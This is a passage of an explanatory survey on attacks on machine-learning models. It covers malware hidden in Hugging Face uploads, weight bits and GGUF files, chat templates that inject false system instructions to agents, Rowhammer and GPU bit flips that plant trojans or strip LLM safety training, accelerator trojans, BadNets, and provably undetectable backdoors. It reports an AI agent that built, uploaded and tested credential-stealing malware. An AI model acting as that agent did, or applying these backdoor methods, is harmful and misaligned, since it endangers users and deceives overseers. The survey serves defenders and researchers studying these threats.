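Fogel and Cohen work for Pillar Security, which has a commercial interest in the threat. A separate paper, *BadTemplate* (2026), describes the same kind of attack and proposes using a language model to look for malicious templates.

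### An AI agent that published malware and leaked its own keys

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's November 2026 report on a fake Llama model, which a new Hugging Face account published on 24 November. The model's files contained a program that collected passwords and access keys. The program could start through Python code named in the configuration, either of two pickle files, or a chat template written to escape its sandbox. PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks the pickle files and the sandbox in transformers blocks the template, but some servers run templates without a sandbox.

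Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had created it. It sent data it found there, including a key for an AI service, a database password and a list of tasks, to one of the attacker's repositories on Hugging Face. JFrog concluded from this leak that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. JFrog has not identified the person who directed it.

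Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. This model had custom code but no weights and no pickle file for a scanner to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no data from real victims. The conclusion about the agent's role comes only from JFrog, which sells security products.

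The program sent stolen data to Hugging Face, so its traffic could pass for normal use on a server that often downloads models. Other attackers had already used the site this way. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, describes malware that kept stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets.

### Malware in the low-order bits of weights

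An attacker can also store malware in the weights themselves. Most models work just as well without the last few of the 23 fraction bits in a 32-bit weight. Suppose that a model has 100 million weights and the attacker overwrites the lowest byte (eight bits) of each one:

100,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 100,000,000 bytes = 100 MB

The malware would take up a quarter of the 400 MB of weights, but no weight would change by more than about 0.003%. A weight of 0.5, for example, could become at most 0.5000152. By the same calculation, Janus and colleagues found room for about 2.4 MB in the 2,359,296 weights of ResNet-18's largest layer. They report that filling that space doesn't visibly change the model's accuracy.

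*SIN2* (Liu, Wen and Jin, 2018) proposed an early version of this attack, in which the stored model carries the payload and the trigger works through the runtime. The concern was for customers who get both the model and the runtime from outside providers.

StegoNet (2020) tried four ways of hiding malware:

- Low-order substitution overwrites the last bits of each weight.
- Resilience training overwrites larger parts of some weights and retrains the others to compensate.
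- Value mapping looks for weights whose bits already resemble pieces of the malware.
- Sign mapping uses only whether each weight is positive or negative, so it has the least room.

In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid malware in a model by overwriting three of the four bytes in each chosen weight. They set the remaining byte, which holds the sign and most of the exponent, to keep the weight small, typically between 0.0078 and 0.0313 in magnitude. They hid 26.8 MB of malware in a 178 MB model that recognises clothing, and its accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point from 93.75%. Retraining the untouched layers afterwards let them hide 36.9 MB with the same limit on accuracy loss.

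They also compared their method with StegoNet on three public models. The table shows accuracy without malware and with it for two of them.

| Method | ResNet-18 (45 MB) | With 12.8 MB of malware | MobileNet (14 MB) | With 1.7 MB of malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilModel | 69.8% | 60.3% | 71.9% | 68.5% |
| Low-order substitution | 70.7% | 61.3% | 70.9% | 0.2% |
| Resilience training | 70.7% | 69.7% | 70.9% | 32.5% |
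| Value mapping | 70.7% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 54.7% |
| Sign mapping | 70.7% | Doesn't fit | 70.9% | Doesn't fit |

Wang and colleagues write that their method preserves accuracy better than resilience training. This is true for MobileNet but false for ResNet-18, although they didn't retrain their own models for this comparison. MobileNet's collapse under low-order substitution is surprising, because 1.7 MB of malware spread evenly over its roughly 3.4 million weights would replace only four bits in each, which shouldn't ruin a 32-bit model. StegoNet may have packed the malware into fewer weights or used a different number format.

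In a later paper, the EvilModel researchers filled slightly more than 48% of a model with malware, according to *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023). *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) attributes this large capacity to storing weights with more bits than the models need. Many current language models use 16 bits per weight or fewer, so they have much less room for hidden data. One common 16-bit format has only seven fraction bits, so less than a byte per weight is spare.

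Malware in the weights can't run by itself, because the runtime only uses the altered bytes as numbers in its calculations. EvilModel therefore needs a separate extractor, already running on the victim's computer, to assemble the bytes in the right order, check that they are intact and run the result. An attacker who can already run an extractor there could often just download the malware, so the main benefit of using a model is that it hides the delivery. When Wang and colleagues uploaded some of their altered models to VirusTotal, none of the 58 antivirus programs flagged them.

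Attackers can also distribute the extractor with the model. Janus and colleagues note that a malicious pickle file can decode the hidden malware and run it, so the victim only has to load the model. The survey *Stegomalware* (2021) describes how StegoNet's designers proposed triggers based on the model's scores or their ranking, which would start the malware only after the model had processed a suitable input.

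A buyer can destroy this kind of payload without finding it. Fine-tuning changes the stored bytes, and even a few wrong bytes will usually make a program useless. Converting 32-bit weights to 16 bits removes the lowest byte.

### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

Hiding malware in a GGUF file is simpler. The file's header lists where each tensor (a block of weights) is, and programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts listed there. An attacker can therefore add an entire program after the last tensor without affecting the model.

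Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports real cases that Malspark, a security project, found in November. An account called Mir2k had uploaded two language models with Windows malware stored after the last tensor. The malware can steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. On 26 November the account replaced the models' harmless chat templates with ones that made the models begin every reply with a command to extract and start the malware. The user had to copy the command and run it. Loading a model did not start the malware, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) points out.

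A second account, timdedid, had published three copies of a model aimed at AI agents. If a message contained "What is", the model's template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. Malspark could not obtain the script, so what it did is unknown.

These five were the only malicious models Malspark found when it scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November, or about one in 655,000. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so the rate among those was about one in 45,000. The second rate is more relevant to people who use GGUF files, but both are very low. The risk was also concentrated, since all five repositories advertised "uncensored" models, which answer requests that the original versions would refuse.

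Together, the five had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The title of Malspark's article calls these "2400+ Victims", although Düzgün notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Nobody knows how many computers the malware infected. Attackers can also inflate the counts. The news site Claw Times reported that HiddenLayer suspected this of a fake OpenAI repository with 244,000 downloads.

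The total of five comes from a Malspark article that also promotes Malspark's own scanner, gguf-radar, but other evidence supports the individual cases. In *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Cornelißen (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Cornelißen also found a copy of one of the malicious files, with a matching checksum, still available from Ollama on 29 November.

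Malspark searched for malicious templates and hidden data in GGUF files, so the low count doesn't measure trojans learned in training or malware in low-order bits. A scan of public repositories also misses private ones and those the site has already removed. For example, Hugging Face had disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories two days earlier. Some attackers don't need a malicious model file. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes pages that lead visitors to malware elsewhere.

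### What safetensors and file scanners leave open

Hugging Face developed safetensors as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file holds weights and a description of them, with no executable code. The table shows which hiding places the format removes and how scanners performed in the cases above.

| Hiding place | Does safetensors remove it? | Scanner results |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle instructions | Yes | Many warnings, but two test models passed |
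| Custom code | No, because it is in separate files | No Hugging Face warning for the AI agent's second model |
| Chat template | No, because it is in a separate file | No Hugging Face warning for a test model from Fogel and colleagues |
| Bytes after the last tensor | Yes, because the loader rejects such files | Missed by antivirus programs, found by gguf-radar |
| Low-order bits | No | Missed by 58 antivirus programs |

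Publishers often keep a pickle copy next to the safetensors version for older software. A program that loads the pickle copy gets none of the protection safetensors provides. PickleBall reports 1.70 billion monthly downloads from repositories with both formats.

Converting old files can be risky too. Hugging Face offered an automatic service that converted PyTorch files to safetensors, which required loading each pickle file. Janus and colleagues described how a malicious upload could take over the service, steal its access token and propose altered files to other repositories under the service's name. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks, but any converter that loads untrusted pickle files without restrictions has the same problem.

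Scanners check for less than their names suggest. *Beyond F1* (2026) describes ModelScan as a search for unsafe calls, Fickling as a tool for decompiling pickle files, and ModelAudit as an inspector of file structure. None of these functions includes deciding whether a sentence in a chat template is malicious. Cornelißen also notes that Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, while a language model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight. A valid checksum or signature doesn't rule out malware that the publisher put in the file.

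The road-sign classifier needs no chat template and probably no custom code, so the city could ask for a safetensors file and build the network from a published design. If the city accepts an ahead-of-time compiled library instead, the weight format no longer protects it, because the library is executable code. The city would have to treat the library like any other untrusted software and run it on a machine with no stored passwords and only the outgoing connections it needs.

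## Altering a model in memory or in the chip that runs it

When the program starts, it copies the compiled classifier's weights and code from disk into memory, and the processor works from that copy. Anyone who changes the copy can change the model's answers without altering the file on disk. The change won't show up in a checksum of that file, even if the city has already tested the classifier, scanned it for malware and matched its checksum to the supplier's. An altered chip can also swap weights after reading them from memory, which leaves the copy in memory intact too.

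### Overwriting weights in a running program

In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Costales, Mao and colleagues changed weights this way with ordinary software. Their attacker has administrator rights on the victim's machine and knows the model's structure and weights, perhaps from taking apart another copy of the same product. TensorFlow, the framework they used, stores neighbouring weights together in memory, so a program can search for the first few values and overwrite those that follow.

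Sending a whole new model to the machine might attract attention, since the largest one in the experiments takes up 184 MB. The attacker therefore computes a small patch beforehand. They add the trigger to copies of some training examples, give the copies the label they want, and calculate how strongly each weight affects the error on the mixed data. Then they retrain only the most influential weights in each layer.

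The table shows what happened when the researchers changed one continuous run of up to 100 weights in every layer.

| Model | Weights | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attacker's answer with the trigger, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious-PDF detector | 107,400 | 96.5%, 95.7% | 54.1%, 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 3.3 million | 99.2%, 98.2% | 8.9%, 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 45.9 million | 95.0%, 92.9% | 9.9%, 97.0% |
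| Steering angle | 2.1 million | 98.1%, 100.0% | 33.2%, 99.9% |

The starting rate for the PDF test is high because the attacker wants the answer "harmless", which was correct for half of the test files. The starting rate for the steering test is high because any angle within 30 degrees of the target was accepted.

For the CIFAR-10 model, the researchers also tried changing 1,000 weights, 250 in each of four layers. These make up 0.002% of the model's weights and take up about 4 KB. The attack succeeded 92.8% of the time when they picked the weights individually and 90.8% of the time when they changed four continuous runs of weights. Clean accuracy fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, which an owner who keeps measuring accuracy could notice.

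An attacker with administrator rights could simply replace the model's answers, but patching the weights in memory may better conceal the attack's purpose. Costales and colleagues argue that investigators can eventually work out what injected code does, but may never work out the purpose of a few hundred changed numbers. The patch also leaves no trace in the model file, though it is lost when the program restarts and reloads the original weights.

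### How Rowhammer flips a bit

An attacker can use Rowhammer to change memory without administrator rights. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Each access to a row slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows, and thousands of accesses between two refreshes can flip the bit in a weak cell there. The attacker's program only has to read its own data repeatedly, if that data is stored close enough to the victim's.

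Even among the exponent bits, the choice of bit makes a large difference. For example, the 32-bit weight 0.09375 equals 1.5 × 2⁻⁴. The format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so it stores −4 as 123, or 01111011 in binary.

| Exponent bit flipped | Stored exponent | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 01111011 (123) | 1.5 × 2⁻⁴ = 0.09375 |
| Third from the right | 01111111 (127) | 1.5 × 2⁰ = 1.5 |
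| First on the left | 11111011 (251) | 1.5 × 2¹²⁴ ≈ 3.2 × 10³⁷ |

The last of these would overwhelm every other number in the network and ruin all its answers. A sixteenfold increase is more useful for a trojan, because it can strengthen one connection without changing most ordinary answers.

### From several flips to one

*TBT* (2019) describes the Targeted Bit Trojan, the first trojan that an attacker inserts by changing a few weights after the model is in use. The paper proposes using Rowhammer to flip bits in those weights. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reports the first complete attack of this kind on real hardware and finds that earlier designs relied on overly optimistic assumptions about which bits Rowhammer can flip.

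Later attacks needed only one bit flip. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, which inserts a trojan into a full-precision image classifier this way. OneFlip had an average success rate of 99.6% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.06% on average. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) describes a one-flip attack on quantised models, with an average success rate of 98.9% and no average loss of accuracy.

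*ROBBIN* (2026) raises a practical objection. Only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and hammering a row flips the weak cells in neighbouring rows, including those the attacker doesn't want to flip. A standard 4,096-byte page holds 1,024 32-bit weights, so at that rate it would contain about 16 weak cells. Even if one of them is the bit the attacker needs, about four of the other 15 would be sign or exponent bits, where a flip can do serious damage, though some would already hold the value they flip to.

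How much this matters depends on the memory module. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, whose attack on compiled models is described below, reports 17,366 weak cells in 256 MB, or about one for every four pages. Unwanted flips would be rare on that module, but the attacker would have to search more pages for the right cell.

### Graphics memory

Until 2025, this research covered only the main memory of ordinary processors, but most large models run on graphics cards. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (*GPUHammer*, 2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. The card's memory has a built-in defence that tracks up to 16 heavily used rows, so they hammered up to 24 rows at once. They found eight weak cells in the four memory banks they tested.

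They then tried four of these cells on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two cells lined up with the highest exponent bit, where a flip from 0 to 1 typically multiplies a weight by 65,536. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.3% to below 0.1%. The other two cells lined up with fraction bits and had almost no effect. These accuracies are the worst of 50 attempts with different weights, but eight attempts were usually enough.

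The attack destroys the model, so it isn't a trojan. It also requires the attacker and the victim to share a GPU with memory error correction switched off. The researchers found no bit flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080, but they don't conclude that those GPUs are safe.

In 2026 the attacks became much more serious. GDDRHammer and GeForge reach the computer's main memory by flipping bits in the tables that record where a graphics card's data lies. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers tested 25 cards with GDDR6 memory and found most vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7. According to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, both attacks fail if the owner turns on the IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique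 Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) describes a third attack, GPUBreach, which exploits flaws in the card's driver and takes over the machine even with the IOMMU on.

An attacker who has taken over the machine can write any weights they like, as in the live patching attack, without needing a weak memory cell in the right place.

### Language models and robots

Random bit flips rarely ruin a language model. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), researchers randomly flipped 3 in every 10,000 weight bits of OPT-125M, a small language model, in each of 500 runs. The model's ability to predict text collapsed in only 26 runs (5.2%), even though each run must have involved roughly 200,000 flips.

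Bit flips are far more damaging when an attacker chooses which bits to flip. *TFL* (2026) describes an earlier attack that severely damaged models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with one flip each. Another attack disabled safety training with fewer than 25 flips. Lyngaas reported further research on hardware attacks in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (October 2026).

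An attacker may be able to use a public model to find bits that cause damage when flipped, then flip the same bits in a private model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) took single-bit flips that damage a language model and applied them, without a new search, to models that combine it with image recognition. Accuracy fell by at least half in every configuration tested.

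Most of these attacks change the model's behaviour on all inputs, so they have no trigger. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends the method to agents, which work in several steps and so give an attacker more places to interfere. *FlipVLA* (2026), however, creates a trojan in models that control robots. When a particular object is in view, the robot fails its task in 90% to 100% of cases. Without the object, its success rate falls by at most 1.5 percentage points. The tests covered two models and four sets of tasks.

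### Flips in compiled code

Compiling a model gives the attacker a second target because it turns the model's structure into machine code at fixed positions in a file. In eager execution, a Python program sets the order of operations, and that program is much harder to alter with a bit flip.

Flipping a bit in an instruction can change which calculation a program performs, whereas flipping one in a weight changes only a number in that calculation. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* describes a case in which a flip made the program compare the wrong value, so every thread skipped its share of a layer. In another case, the program wrote a block of results two bytes away from the correct position, then read the shifted bytes back as enormous numbers.

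Yanzuo Chen and colleagues examined 16 models compiled with TVM and Glow. They counted a bit as vulnerable if flipping it alone reduced a classifier to random guessing without crashing the program, and used similar tests for a model that generates images. Between 0.5% and 7.5% of the code bits were vulnerable. They report an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits per model, although their individual counts average 16,833. Quantised models had over 10,000 each, so quantisation gave little protection.

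The attacker needs the model's structure, which is often public, and the same compiler, but not the weights. They train ten models with this structure on random noise, compile them, and look for bits that are vulnerable in all ten. About 70% of these bits were also vulnerable in the victim's model, compared with 2% of bits chosen at random. The search took about 41 hours per model, but an attacker can reuse the results against every model with the same structure.

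Forty-five attacks on real memory needed an average of 1.4 bit flips, and 71% succeeded with the first flip. The accuracy of one ResNet50 model fell from 87.2% to 10.0%, which is chance level for ten classes.

They describe such attacks as stealthy because so few bits change, but a road-sign classifier that gets nine out of ten signs wrong would soon be noticed. Many of the flips make the model assign the same label to almost every picture, which gives the attacker some control over the answer but no trigger.

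An attacker can also alter the code that runs a model. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) flip one bit in the runtime's code, so the attack does not depend on a particular model. It evades all the defences they considered, because those protect the model rather than the runtime. Attackers may also come to need less knowledge of a model to alter its weights, as *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) proposes.

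### Trojans built into an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, designed to run neural networks quickly. Several companies usually contribute to its design, and another often manufactures it. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, were the first to propose that one of these companies could build a trojan into the circuit. They assumed the chip contains one fixed model whose weights the attacker knows.

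The attacker chooses an input and records the values it produces just before a certain layer. A small added circuit detects those values, and a second one changes the outputs of selected neurons so the final label is wrong. In the simulations, the attack worked on nearly 100% of chosen inputs and changed no answers on the ordinary test pictures.

The researchers say in their abstract that changing 0.03% of the neurons in one layer was enough to produce a specified label, but in their detailed results that figure is for attacks that accept any wrong label. Producing a specified label took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons instead of two. They did not build the circuit, so their expectation that existing tests would miss it is untested.

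Most accelerators run whichever model the customer loads, so an attacker at the factory can't know the weights. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a trojan that the attacker programs later. Someone adds a dormant circuit during design or manufacture. Once the chip is in use, an attacker copies the model from a device, calculates which weights to change, and loads the replacements into the circuit, for example while a car containing the chip is in a workshop.

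The accelerator receives the model in pieces because its own memory is too small to hold all of it. The added circuit checks the address of each piece and, when it finds a match, substitutes the stored weights just before the calculation. The model file, main memory and software remain unchanged.

The researchers put the trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx on a reconfigurable chip. They wanted a road-sign classifier to read a stop sign as "right of way" when a pattern covers 6.25% of the picture. Changing seven weights gave 90% success at full precision, but the accelerator uses 8-bit weights, which weakened the trojan. With 30 weights changed, the attack succeeded 78.15% of the time. Accuracy stayed at about 94%, the same as for the quantised model without the trojan. The circuit grew by 0.24% and ran just as fast.

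The paper says the 30 weights are 0.069% of the model, but that figure appears to count only the roughly 44,000 weights in the last layer, so the share of the whole network is much smaller. The researchers loaded the replacements by reprogramming the entire chip. A manufactured accelerator could not be reprogrammed this way, so a real attacker would have to include a hidden way to load them.

### The access each attack needs

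| Attack | Access | Must the attacker know the weights? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live patching | Administrator rights on the machine | Yes | Trojan |
| OneFlip | An ordinary program on the same machine | Yes | Trojan |
| GPUHammer | An ordinary program on the same graphics card | No | Ruined model |
| Flips in compiled code | An ordinary program on the same machine | No, only the structure and compiler | Ruined model or one fixed answer |
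| Clements and Lao's circuit | The chip's design or manufacture | Yes | Trojan for one chosen input |
| Programmable circuit | The chip's design or manufacture, then the device in use | Yes, but only after manufacture | Trojan |

If the city runs its classifier on its own locked-down computer, an attacker would have to break in before trying any of the first four attacks, but on a rented machine the attacker may only need to become another customer. The chip attacks are the hardest to carry out, and Warnecke and colleagues expect them mainly from governments and very large companies.

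### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each group of data so it can repair one flipped bit and detect two. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used 6.5% of the memory. Error correction is off by default on such cards, and some cards don't have it. The A100 and some newer cards have error correction built into the memory chips.

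For about a year, Nvidia recommended error correction as the defense against Rowhammer (Amir, 2026, in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*). Then, in August 2026, an attack called GPUThor defeated it on an A6000 and took over the host computer, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). Error correction is still worth enabling on a shared card because it blocks simpler attacks such as GPUHammer, but it is no longer sufficient. It does nothing against live patching, because the memory computes new check bits for the attacker's weights, as it does for any valid data.

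### Integrity checks while the model runs

A program can also periodically compute a checksum of the weights in memory and compare it with the original checksum. At 1 GB per second, checking a 184 MB model takes about 0.18 seconds, so a check every minute would use 0.3% of one processor core's time. An attacker could still patch the model, present the trigger and restore the old weights between two checks. More frequent checks shorten this gap but use more processor time.

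The check should cover the code as well. Each of the 16 compiled models contained less than 1 MB of machine code, so including it would add very little overhead. None of the five existing defences that Yanzuo Chen and colleagues considered would stop their attack. *ObfusBFA* (2025) is one of the few defences that aim to protect both weights and code.

If the check is part of the compiled model, a bit flip can disable it, and an attacker with administrator rights can switch off any checking program on the same system. Running the check on a separate trusted processor would be safer, but it would add hardware and complexity.

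### Keeping tenants apart

Rowhammer works only if the attacker's data lies near the victim's in memory. Nvidia's multi-instance mode divides a card's memory between customers, and its confidential-computing mode gives each customer at least one whole card. Lin and colleagues expect both to block their attack but did not test this. Both modes can leave capacity unused, since a customer with a small model may occupy a whole card or a fixed share of one.

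### Checking the chip

None of these measures detects a trojan in the accelerator, because the weights in memory are correct. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it runs, would not reveal it either. The owner could run the same quantised model in software and compare the answers, but they would differ only on pictures with the trigger. Warnecke and colleagues suggest disabling the trojan by having software rearrange the weights before sending them to the accelerator, so that the trojan replaces the wrong ones. This would not show whether a trojan was there.

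To find the malicious circuit itself, an examiner would have to photograph the chip layer by layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct its design. They would then still have to recognise a few malicious parts in an unfamiliar circuit, and the result would apply only to the chip they had taken apart.

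## Trojans left by whoever trains the model

Putting a trojan in a chip requires access to a factory or a break-in, but the company that trains the road-sign classifier needs neither because it sets the model's weights. If it trains a trojan into them, the matching checksum and the error-correcting memory will protect the trojan along with the rest of the model.

### What a customer gives up

A city that trains its own classifier controls the photographs, the training procedure and the resulting weights. It gives up some of that control when it outsources, and how much depends on the arrangement.

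| Arrangement | Training data | Training procedure | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full outsourcing | The city supplies photographs, but the trainer can add others | Trainer | The trainer delivers them and the city can test them |
| Fine-tuning service | The city supplies the last examples; someone else chose the data for the original model | Service | The service delivers them, or keeps them and only answers requests |
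| Downloaded model that the city fine-tunes | The publisher chose the original data, the city the rest | Publisher first, then the city | The city has them, but many may still be the publisher's |

*BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, describes full outsourcing as an exchange between a customer and a trainer. The customer specifies the network design and sends the training data. The trainer returns weights, and the customer accepts them if they reach an agreed accuracy on examples the customer has kept back. The trainer can't add a hidden branch like DeepPayload's, because the customer would see that the design had changed. But the trainer can add training examples, change the training settings or write some of the weights by hand.

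### The BadNets experiments

The first version of BadNets appeared in 2017, and later researchers adopted its threat model. Its simplest experiment used a network that classifies handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. The training set included extra copies of some images with the pixel added and the label changed to a wrong digit, and training then proceeded as usual. Across all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, the attack succeeded at least 99.91% of the time. The error rate on digits without the trigger stayed between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for a clean network.

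Their next network had to find American traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The trigger was a picture about the size of a sticky note, pasted on the sign.

| Trigger | Stop signs read as speed limits | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | Not applicable | 90.0% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |
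| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |

In their introduction, Gu and colleagues put the loss of accuracy on clean images at under 1%. That is true for the square and flower triggers but not for the bomb. The network with the bomb trigger also read ordinary speed-limit signs correctly only 76.3% of the time, against 88.3% for the clean network. A buyer who checked each kind of sign separately, and knew how a clean network would score, might have questioned the lower accuracy.

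The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Although this is only one photograph, it shows that the trigger can work through a camera, because a trainer can teach the network to recognise an object at different sizes. The triggers of ImpNet and DcL-BD lack this advantage because they depend on exact pixel values.

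### What survived retraining

In the transfer-learning experiment, a user downloads the American network and adapts it to classify Swedish signs into five categories. The user keeps the early layers, which detect shapes, and retrains the last three from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting networks.

| Starting point | Ordinary signs | Signs with the trigger |
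|---|---|---|
| Clean American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Network with a trojan | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Same, with the trojan strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Same, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trojan survived because the American network had three groups of neurons, in a layer the user kept, that responded only to the trigger. They still fired when the trigger appeared on Swedish signs, but the new final layers had not been trained on that signal, so the attacker lost control over which wrong label the network produced. To strengthen the trojan, the researchers multiplied the weights leading into those neurons before the user downloaded the network.

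The 25% drop in accuracy given in the paper's abstract compares the clean network with the version strengthened 20 times, on signs with the trigger (70.2% to 45.1%). Without strengthening, the trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, and it lowered even the clean network's accuracy by 2.5 points. The strengthened network was also 4.4 points less accurate on ordinary signs, though a user with nothing to compare it with might attribute this to the small differences between American and Swedish roads. The experiment doesn't cover a user who retrains every layer.

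### Why a good test score isn't enough

Suppose the city holds back 1,000 photographs and the delivered classifier labels every one correctly. The city can then be 95% confident that the classifier mislabels fewer than about 0.3% of such photographs, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With a million photographs, the limit would fall to about 0.0003%.

Both figures apply to photographs that arrive by chance, but an attacker can put the sticker on a stop sign deliberately. If no test photograph shows a stop sign with the sticker, the score doesn't measure how the classifier responds to one, however many photographs the city uses. The attacker doesn't need to see the test set and only has to keep ordinary accuracy high enough for the customer to accept the model.

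The city could put stickers on its test signs, but it would have to guess which sticker triggers the Trojan. Trojan detectors are designed to automate that guess. Whether any detector could always succeed is partly a mathematical question.

### A trojan that no amount of querying can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company later charges applicants to tell them how to change a few insignificant digits in their application so that the model approves it.

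Their first construction uses a digital signature scheme. Such a scheme has a secret key, which produces signatures, and a public key, with which anyone can check them. Producing a valid signature without the secret key is infeasible. The trojan works in three steps:

1. The trainer treats part of every input as a message and the rest, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature on that message.
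2. The trainer adds a signature checker, which contains only the public key, alongside the ordinary model.
3. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the answer. Otherwise the ordinary model's answer goes through.

Almost no input carries a valid signature by accident. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) exist, and most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Someone who sees several doctored applications can't use them to doctor another, because each signature fits only its own message.

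A signature of several hundred bits is hard to fit in a loan form but fits easily in a road-sign photograph with 3,072 colour values, since changing only the lowest bit of each value gives 3,072 bits. Like ImpNet's image trigger, a signature hidden this way suits uploaded files better than camera input, although error-correcting codes could make it less fragile.

The guarantee covers customers who only query the model. Anyone who examines the network may notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. A city that had specified the design could reject the extra parts. Finding the checker would still not reveal a working trigger, because the secret key isn't in the model. With ImpNet, by contrast, an auditor who understood the added code could read the trigger from it.

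They also proved that a trainer can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves it unchanged. The rewritten network gives the same answers, has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. Fine-tuning would then fail as a defence, but a customer who saw that no weights had changed would have good reason to reject the network.

### A trojan that can't be found in the weights

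The stronger result concerns a simpler kind of model, which uses random Fourier features. The first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Training adjusts only the final weights, w, in

score(x) = w₁ cos(2π(g₁ · x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂ · x + b₂)) + …

where each g is a list of random numbers, each b is a random constant, and the model answers yes if the score is positive.

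The attacker picks a secret list of numbers, k, and draws every g so that g · k lies very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, plus whole turns that make no difference. The half turn reverses each cosine's sign. If the terms of the score were 0.8 and −0.3, they become −0.8 and 0.3, so the score changes from 0.5 to −0.5 and the answer changes from yes to no.

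To anyone who doesn't know k, the doctored numbers look like ordinary random ones. Telling them apart would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Researchers have shown that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) for which nobody knows an efficient method. If no such method exists, no efficient test can identify the trojan, even one that uses all the weights and training data. The researchers give a similar construction for a more common type of network with one hidden layer. It assumes instead that a faint pattern in a few of many noisy variables is hard to find.

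The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that the provider trained the model correctly would therefore have to cover the randomness too.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient detector catches every trojan. They conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but the theorem doesn't show that detectors fail against the trojans people actually plant. The stronger result doesn't cover the city's classifier, because training changes every layer of it, and the researchers leave open whether such a trojan could survive that. This trojan is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input before and after doctoring can subtract one from the other and obtain k.

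In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the trojan with two standard Python libraries, so the attack doesn't require specialist cryptographic software. In a model with 64 inputs and 1,200 random features, adding the key changed 86.9% of answers at first and 99.9% after they tightened one setting. The trojaned model's accuracy was 68.8%, against 68.4% for a clean model. Six statistical checks of the weights and answers found no significant difference between the two models.

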